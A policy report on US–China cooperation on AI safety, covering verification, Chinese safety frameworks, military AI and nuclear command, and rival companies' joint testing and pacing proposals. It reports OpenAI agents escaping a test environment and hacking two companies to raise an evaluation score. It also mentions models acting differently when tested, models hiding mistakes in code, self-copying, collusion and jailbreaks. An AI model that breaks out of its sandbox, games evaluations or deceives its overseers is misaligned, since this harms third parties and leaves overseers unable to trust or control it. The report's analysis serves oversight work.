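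Keeping the subjects formally separate will not stop an official from quietly postponing a new export control to protect an upcoming meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June 2026, less than a month after Beijing confirmed the new dialogue, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It is slightly reassuring that the prospect of talks did not prevent that order. But the order applied to foreigners in general, so it is weak evidence about how Washington would treat a measure aimed at China alone.

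#### Nobody can check the promises

On 8 September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even if China promised to pause, the United States would need a way to know that it had. Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The agreement was short-lived, partly because it depended on each side's intentions and neither trusted the other to judge them.

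Vague language makes checking even harder. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which an American might take to mean that AI should not harm its users. Kimmel points out that such words can also mean protecting a government's security, or its domestic technology, from foreigners. Two delegations could sign the same sentence and then accuse each other of breaking it. Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of documents also faces this problem, since an apparent overlap may hide different aims.

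Most of the reports respond by asking for very few promises. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, argues that joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing do not require the two countries to have the same laws. Sheehan calls the approach "AI safety in parallel," in which each country improves its own precautions out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The Americans needn't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing takes a risk very seriously, but after several hours of detailed questions, they should be able to tell whether their counterparts have thought about the risk and worked on safeguards.

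That evidence is useful but limited. A well-informed scientist in the talks may have no influence over the companies that train the models, and Sheehan admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. The approach works best for measures that benefit a country even if the other side doesn't take them, such as testing its own models for bioweapon skills.

Slowing down AI development is different, because a country that slows down while its rival carries on may lose its lead. The Center for American Progress says serious talks about pacing require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust, and for now it asks the two governments only to explore the idea. Talks can begin on that basis, but an agreement to slow down would have to overcome Bessent's objection, and for that each government would need a way to check what the other's companies were training.

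## Chinese proposals for international safety research

Some Chinese scholars have proposed ways for rival countries to check each other's AI systems, but the Chinese government's proposals barely cover this. The government's proposals include several areas of safety research that also appear on Western lists, and they give at least as much space to helping developing countries obtain AI and to making the United Nations the main forum for writing AI rules.

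### What the government texts name

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry urged countries to develop technology for governing AI and to use AI to prevent AI risks. It also supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group worried about human extinction from AI, includes these passages in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects encouraging Chinese statements and leaves out discouraging ones.

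The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more specific. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology policy, translated its thirteen points. The one that deals mainly with safety calls for risk assessments, systems for testing models, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more research on interpretability and transparency. Other points propose safety standards for open-source communities, joint laboratories, and *mutual recognition* of safety-testing platforms. Under mutual recognition, a model that passed safety tests in Shanghai would not have to repeat them elsewhere. This would save developers money, but an American agency would have to trust a Chinese laboratory's results.

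China's main domestic guide to these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version divided risks into those from the technology itself and those from its use. The revision added a third group, for wider effects on society, and put more emphasis on preventing loss of control.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which Xi Jinping opened, ended with a statement from its chair, published in full by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The statement repeats the earlier requests for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. It adds newer concerns about the threat that advanced models pose to power, finance, telecommunications and transport, and about AI agents, which it says should have clear limits on what they may decide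 and leave a record of what they do.

| Area | Chinese government text | Western lists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluating risks | 2025 plan | Common, though American authors would withhold methods for testing weapon skills |
| Sharing information on threats; emergency response | 2025 plan; 2026 statement | Common, as incident reporting |
| Safety standards | 2025 plan; 2026 statement | Common |
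| Limits on AI agents and records of their actions | 2026 statement | Close to the agent standards marked in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* |
| Safety standards for open-source communities | 2025 plan | Partly matched by work on open-weight models in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* |
| Interpretability | 2025 plan | A research priority, but rarely named as safe to share |
| Computing power, datasets and training for developing countries | 2025 plan; 2026 statement | Not treated as safety research |

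Neither conference text mentions elicitation or hardware-enabled mechanisms. Leaving out the latter is understandable, since US export controls give Chinese companies reason to distrust chips with such mechanisms.

### The reasons officials give

Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that AI should serve as a global public good. The IDAIS scientists use nearly the same phrase for AI *safety*. The difference affects what countries would have to share. Treating safety as a public good might require an American company to share its method for stopping a model from helping with bioweapons, while treating AI itself as one might also require the company to give other countries access to the model.

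Chinese officials connect this to fairness. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It proposes giving poorer countries computing power, training and simple AI tools. China has also created a body for this purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Governments signed the agreement to establish it at the 2026 conference.

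Capacity-building can also improve safety. Criminals can attack a poorly defended water system from anywhere, and a country without skilled testers cannot tell whether an imported model is dangerous. This is the weakest-link problem Blomquist and colleagues describe. But most of the help the 2025 plan offers would spread AI rather than precautions. The main exceptions are recognised testing platforms and joint laboratories, which would do more for safety if the laboratories researched it.

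Chinese officials want the UN to lead because every country has a voice there, whereas they see smaller groups of rich countries as excluding the developing world. The UN is a reasonable place to agree on a definition of an AI incident, but a poor one for discussing how to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens, a subject that even two governments would hesitate to discuss with each other.

Chinese officials come closest to the Western scientists' reasons when they argue for human control of AI. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, called for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control.

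### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", which in English usually refers to preventing accidents, and "security", which usually refers to stopping attackers. In Chinese politics, it also covers threats to public order.

The *Qiushi* essay uses the word *anquan* broadly. A single paragraph on *anquan* risks covers faked recordings of politicians, altered historical footage, and false content that stirred up public opinion in several countries. It also covers automated attacks on city water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and AI that escapes human control and threatens human survival. An English-speaking reader would probably class these as misinformation, cybersecurity, military policy and AI safety.

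An American institute might agree to develop *anquan* tests with a Chinese laboratory. The Americans would expect to test whether a model can attack a power station, but the Chinese partners might also want to test whether its answers could inflame public opinion. Software that detects a faked recording of a minister is useful in any country, but a censor could use the public opinion test to train models to avoid true statements that the Party dislikes. The Americans would then have helped with censorship under an agreement that both sides honestly described as safety research.

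Chinese testing programmes combine these subjects. Concordia AI (2024) describes a benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, that covered both red lines and social ethics. At the same forum in Shanghai, Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, recommended research on both interpretability and controlling the values that models express.

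English translations can hide the ambiguity of the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The English version of the 2025 plan has a point on "AI safety governance", and the English version of the 2026 chair's statement includes a warning about "security risks". "Safety" and "security" probably both translate *anquan* here. Partners would do better to agree on a list of tests than on which word to use.

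### What scholars and institutes propose

#### Checks that do not depend on trust

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes the most developed Chinese argument for joint verification. Dong (2026) begins *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* by complaining that American institutions write most of the standards for dangerous models, American companies build the models, and access tends to follow political alliances. Dong thinks terms such as "safety case" now also serve to protect American companies and justify export controls.

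Dong accepts, however, that the risks are real and that Washington faces the same problem, since a Chinese promise of safety means little if nobody outside China can check it. Dong would begin cooperating before trust exists, whereas many diplomats would try to build trust first. The model is Cold War arms control, in which seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections let each side check the other without relying on its goodwill.

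Before a model's release, testers would check whether it can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive or manipulate people. After release, the system would keep records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and these records would be hard to alter without detection. Cryptography could let an outsider verify that an event had happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore would decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

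Dong's proposal is close to the Venice plan and to the area that Bucknall and colleagues rated favourably. It depends partly on tests, and Dong concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Dong therefore wants checks to continue throughout a model's use and to be designed on the assumption that someone will try to cheat. Dong leaves open who would choose the red lines or supply the test data, and expects both questions to remain contentious.

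#### Laboratories and the safety association

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more of the technical work. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The principle is clear but hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit of measurement.

The laboratory also produced a risk-management framework with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and earlier warning levels for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-copying, and collusion between systems. The two conference texts omit such thresholds. Concordia AI reports that researchers then tested 18 leading models against them. An American company's safety team could compare much of the framework with its own rules. Another of the laboratory's projects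 uses formal verification to check code written by AI agents.

Concordia AI favours exchanges between experts as well as written frameworks. In July 2025 it joined the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua in running a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of leading Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. It appeared in February 2025, and an official of China's economic planning agency later confirmed that it has government support. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but a coalition may find it harder than a single agency to make commitments.

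CAICT released an updated set of safety commitments for Chinese companies at the association's session of the 2025 conference. Seventeen companies had joined the first version in December 2024, and five more, including ZTE and Vivo, brought the total to 22. The companies promise to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data, protect infrastructure, and be open about their models. A sixth promise covers research and the prevention of "frontier" risks, a term the text does not define. The update dropped an earlier reference to AI agents but added a seventh promise, to take part in international discussions and exchange good practices. CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the first six promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any single company does.

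Chinese experts' proposals differ. In 2024 Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped to convene the IDAIS meetings, suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, whereas the IDAIS statements had called for at least a third. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported the larger share. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, questioned the Western habit of organising rules around risk and said that China starts from values. An agreement on risk thresholds would therefore have to address differences in concepts as well as language.

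### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry took public comments until 15 November. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered transfers within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

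China's draft export rules would ban exports of AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. They would require licences for other AI technologies, including tools that help find software flaws. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters could also face restrictions. Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites and apps because the underlying technology would stay in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

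The most important exemption for safety researchers covers technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so a Chinese scientist could discuss a published method for testing deception with an American colleague. The ministry also told reporters that licences would be nearly automatic for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help.

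Unpublished work on hacking would be harder to share. The draft would restrict tools that find flaws and ban tools that write malicious code, and a tester may need either kind to find out whether a model can attack a bank. Guest and Williams would also keep American tests for offensive abilities away from China. The two sides have thus reached similar conclusions about one of the most sensitive parts of safety research, because each fears what the other, or a criminal, might do with it.

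The ministry said that the controls would keep dangerous tools away from non-state actors and keep AI under human control. These are plausible reasons for restricting malicious code, but they do not explain why the same announcement covers solar panels. Two months earlier, Dong had complained that Washington cited safety to shut out competitors, and an American official could now make the same complaint about Beijing.

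### Diplomacy and concern

A sceptic can make a good case that China's international offers mainly serve its diplomacy. Help for developing countries wins China support at the UN, and a Shanghai headquarters gives it influence over new rules. Concordia AI found no public body responsible for carrying out the 2025 plan, which appeared under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government. The *Qiushi* essay criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls on AI, though China had proposed its own a month earlier. It also recommends starting with uncontroversial projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These projects could build trust, but they would not make advanced models safer.

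The same essay is also some of the best evidence of real concern. It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop unintended goals and threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

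The warning is more persuasive because Party members read *Qiushi*, and a government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have little reason to alarm its own officials. It also fits what advisers have said. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that systems that run their own training could escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

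Both views are probably partly right. The international texts are largely diplomatic, but the worry about loss of control seems real, at least among scientists and some officials. The strongest evidence of this is the Shanghai laboratory's testing, because a government or laboratory interested only in appearances could have made a speech without running any tests. A foreign scientist looking for a research partner would therefore learn more from that laboratory's results than from another chair's statement.

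Despite this concern, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. In 2024, its chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines, which allow an AI system to improve itself only if humans explicitly approve and help. The company could perhaps satisfy that rule by having engineers approve each round of training, and foreign partners could reasonably ask whether it plans to.

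## Military AI and nuclear command

The clearest limit on AI that the American and Chinese governments have agreed on concerns the use of nuclear weapons, which the scientists' lists leave out. Neither government can check whether the other is complying, and it is unclear how far they have extended the limit since 2024.

### Why only some lists include military AI

*The Singapore Consensus* is limited to general-purpose AI, whereas much military software does a single job, such as guiding a missile or sorting radar signals. Armed forces also seldom let outside researchers study this software. The IDAIS scientists worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control and people misusing them. Their 2024 red lines would bar AI from helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, but would still allow an army to use AI to choose targets. Both groups also wanted support from company employees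 and Chinese academics, who would probably hesitate to sign anything about their own countries' weapons.

Some American authors, such as Camp and Bachman, put military AI first because they wanted topics that governments might accept, and nuclear risk scored well with the people Kimmel consulted. A president can promise how the armed forces will behave because the president commands them, but can promise what OpenAI will build only with a law or OpenAI's consent.

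### The statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

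The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Suppose American satellites detect heat from what might be missile launches. An AI system combines this with radar data, estimates a 97% chance that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to choose. This is consistent with the statement because a human still makes the decision, but a president who has no time to examine the evidence may approve whatever the system recommends. The two leaders set no limits on AI in early warning or in advising commanders, and they did not agree on a method for checking either country's systems.

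In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint article by American and Chinese experts (Sisson), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) points out that the person nominally in charge of a military system often has little real opportunity to intervene. Sun argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control as well as assert it.

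Experts distinguish three arrangements for human oversight. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the individual action. Sun would allow either of the first two in nuclear command. That rule may be looser than the presidents' wording, because it is doubtful that a human controls the decision when a system can launch a missile unless somebody stops it in time.

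A stricter rule would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, including the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun calls a complete ban unrealistic and wants China and the United States to consider the possible benefits too. Sun would instead break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, assess the risk at each one, and look for red lines that both governments could accept.

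It is also hard to say where nuclear command ends. In the joint article, Sun notes that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An AI system that disabled a Chinese communications satellite during a conventional battle might cut off communication with China's nuclear forces, even though no one had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

### What the governments have agreed since

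| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Echoes the nuclear point |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Continued dialogue; humans must keep AI under control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |

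Trump also discussed nuclear weapons with Xi when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and reported "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in a statement on the visit, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

The Washington summit in September produced mainly procedures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

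On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would extend the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to all military force.

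China's account is much vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (republished by Xiong, 2026, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The report doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but there is less evidence that he did than there is for the 2024 nuclear commitment. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

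Bessent's wording is also looser than Biden and Xi's. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", because a commander who launched a hundred drones and let them choose their own targets could truthfully say that a human had been involved in starting the operation. Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, without saying what counts as major.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

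Experts in unofficial talks had agreed on the nuclear principle before the presidents did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants had agreed by early 2024 that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and follow the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

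The participants met quietly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss these questions directly. They plausibly helped prepare the Lima statement, but the order of events doesn't prove it, since officials in both countries had their own reasons to fear an accidental nuclear war.

Early in the talks, the experts found that they lacked common definitions of basic terms. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared six: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They set out what their governments had published on each term and examined the differences, rather than negotiating a single definition. The result, published that August, was two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts.

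That choice makes the glossary less useful as the basis for a treaty but more useful for avoiding misunderstandings over terms such as "autonomous weapons". Dong Ting, who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was partly "understanding why we define things differently."

The experts later turned to AI risks more generally. At the 12th round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Five years of talks had produced a shared principle and a better understanding of each other's vocabulary. This is modest progress, but more than most of the lists have led to.

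### Proposals for avoiding an AI-powered crisis

In the joint article, Melanie Sisson of the American team describes an AI-powered military crisis in four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, a software error makes an American naval drone mistake a Chinese repair ship for an attacker (initiation). The drone rams the ship (action) and sailors die (effect). The Chinese navy then fires on the vessel that launched the drone (response). If that vessel's defences also use AI, a second error could start the cycle again.

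Governments could try to prevent the error or to limit the response, and they cannot work on everything at once. Sisson compares three ways to set priorities:

- *Risk* is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Nobody has an accepted method of estimating the probability.
- *Volume* is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a kind of system could cause a crisis. Some scenarios will be missing from any list.
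- *Maturity* is how soon a system will be ready for military use. Such forecasts need constant updating.

Sisson finds no reason to trust one method more than the others. Sun prefers to begin with the systems closest to use while watching for newer ones that arrive earlier than expected. Sun's approach has a practical advantage, because two governments are more likely to agree on which drones are already flying than on the probability of a war.

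Colin Kahl, also on the American side, offers a list of measures, and Sun adds several that are more political. The table's last column covers whether a rival could tell that a government was keeping its commitments.

| Measure | Proposed by | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of dangerous actions and a common classification of failures | Kahl | There is little to check |
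| Exchange of testing principles and documents on testing procedures, but not code | Kahl | It could read the documents but not confirm that the armed forces follow them |
| Notice of exercises that use AI, with safety lessons afterwards | Kahl | Partly, by watching the exercise |
| Notice before new AI systems enter service | Sun | Rarely, since the AI is hard to see from outside |
| A person's approval before any weapon is fired in routine encounters | Kahl | No, because the shot looks the same either way |
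| Set procedures for contact when an AI system does something unintended | Kahl | Yes, at least when the incident is visible |
| No use of AI to fake official messages, with methods for confirming who is speaking | Kahl | Partly, if the methods expose a fake |
| No use of AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command | Kahl | Only if it detects the intrusion and can identify the cause |
| Human control of other strategic weapons | Sun | Not without access to the systems |

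The proposal on routine encounters is probably the table's most useful limit on autonomous weapons. American and Chinese ships and aircraft regularly follow each other at close range, and a person might hesitate to fire when a machine would not. Kahl restricts the pledge to peacetime, so neither navy would have to give up faster weapons in a war.

Communication matters because the victim of an accident may mistake it for an attack. Xiao Qian of CISS warns in the centre's 2026 report that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. A quick message from the other side could help only if the victim believes it, and an attacker would also have reason to call its attack an accident.

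### United Nations and multilateral texts

China raised concerns about military AI before the two presidents discussed it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalate conflicts. According to MIRI, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that countries should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". Taken literally, this is much stricter than Bessent's rule, which would still allow a machine to kill in a minor action.

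The United States and China have agreed more readily on texts about civilian AI than on texts about military AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on non-military AI. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration from the next summit in that series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

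Sun instead proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle, then taking it to the UN. This might work better than another general declaration because the two countries with the most reason to distrust each other have already accepted the wording.

### Is this area easier or harder?

The nuclear statement best supports the claim that this kind of cooperation is easier. A rival learns nothing about building AI from a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and gains no access to laboratories or military networks. By Bucknall and colleagues' test, such a promise is about as safe as cooperation can be. It can also survive a great deal of rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent still described the understanding on military AI as unrelated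 to competition.

Kahl counters that military AI is unusually hard to verify. The same software, such as a hacking tool, can sit in both civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that uses AI may look exactly like one that does not. An inspector would need enough access to learn how the system works, which could also reveal how to defeat it. Cold War inspectors could count missiles without learning how to disable them, but there is no equally simple way to count a computer's decisions.

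Sun reaches a similar judgement from the Chinese side. The 2026 report advises the governments to deepen the principles they already share and not to rush into military talks or technical cooperation, because nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness. Lonergan would judge the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September, which include no means of verification or enforcement, as *confidence-building measures* rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and less likely to start a war by accident.

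How much the lack of checks matters depends on what a cheater would gain. A government has a strong reason to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake, even if its rival takes no such care. The nuclear promise therefore commits each side mostly to what it would want to do anyway, so it is easy to make and fairly believable, but its effect is limited. However, a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a machine that can retaliate without them.

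A promise to keep humans in control of other weapons needs far more checking than the nuclear promise does, because a navy that secretly breaks it may defeat one that waits for a person to approve every shot. No one has a good way to check such a promise. Advance notice of exercises is therefore a more promising next step than a wider pledge of human control, since a foreign navy can at least see whether a drone swarm flew on the day announced.

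## Cooperation among rival AI companies

Companies build the most capable AI models and discover many of their faults first. The leading American companies have agreed to warn each other about attacks and dangerous abilities, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Since July 2026, the leaders of both companies have also called for the whole industry to slow development, which is much harder to achieve.

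### What companies warn each other about

Rival AI companies cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. One example is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so one company's discovery can help the others fix their own. Information about threats includes the identities and methods of people trying to break into models or tamper with them. Hackers who fail to steal one company's model weights may try to steal another's.

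Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives as examples helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. Competing models tend to gain similar abilities within months of each other, so other companies can learn from a warning what to test for next. They also learn how far ahead the first company is, which makes this the most sensitive of the three kinds of information.

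A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the system was in place and covered advanced cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. But in a May 2026 brief, the Forum still wanted clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. The brief, which the US standards agency NIST has posted, distinguishes sharing from incident reporting. Companies report an incident to an authority within a set time after it happens, but they can warn each other before anything has gone wrong. Because the warnings are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether companies pass on their most embarrassing discoveries.

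The agreement made an earlier promise somewhat more concrete. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to "work toward information sharing", but mostly they promised to set risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

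### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their own safety tests of each other's models. They tested only public models, VentureBeat reported, but had slightly more access than an ordinary customer. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, both companies temporarily relaxed some safeguards outside the model itself, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Testers might otherwise have learned only that the filters worked.

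| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattering users; whistleblowing; self-preservation; helping with misuse; ability to undermine tests and oversight | Putting developers' rules above users' requests; resisting jailbreaks; inventing facts; scheming |
| Main findings | o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse | Claude generally followed the order of priority well, and often declined to answer when it might be wrong |

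PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists the subjects of Anthropic's evaluation, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists those of OpenAI's. Both companies found that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

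The finding about Claude's refusals shows why a company might want to see a rival's results. A model that answers only when it is sure will rarely invent facts, but it will also disappoint users who would have been happy with a good guess. Anthropic could already count Claude's refusals, but OpenAI's tests allowed a comparison with how another developer had handled the same tradeoff.

The companies also avoided the most sensitive tests. OpenAI said that it mainly wanted to understand models' "propensities for harmful action", according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). Tests for these propensities reveal much less than tests for weapon skills. Each company also withheld its weights, training methods and unreleased models. This made the exercise safer for both, but the public was already using every model they examined, so they would have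 found any serious danger only after release.

Commercial relations between Anthropic and OpenAI were poor at the time. Engadget notes that earlier that month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The tests went ahead anyway, which is fairly good evidence that companies can separate safety work from a commercial dispute, but weaker evidence that they will do so regularly. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that the two companies came close to agreeing on another round of tests on public models in 2026.

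### Calls for a slower pace

OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. After OpenAI revealed this on 21 July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

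The dilemma in that headline comes from game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. A company that slows alone loses customers to its rival, and one that carries on while its rival slows can win customers. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up in a race neither wanted. An agreement can solve this only if each side expects the other to keep it.

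A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

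Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now because work on preventing risks was falling behind. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

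*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. The speed limit is a compulsory wait between finishing a powerful model and using it to build the next one. If the new model has learned to hide mistakes in its code, the wait gives its developers time to notice before it writes the code that trains its successor. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

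Anthropic adopted a weaker version on its own. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The prisoner's dilemma would predict a shorter voluntary wait, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden.

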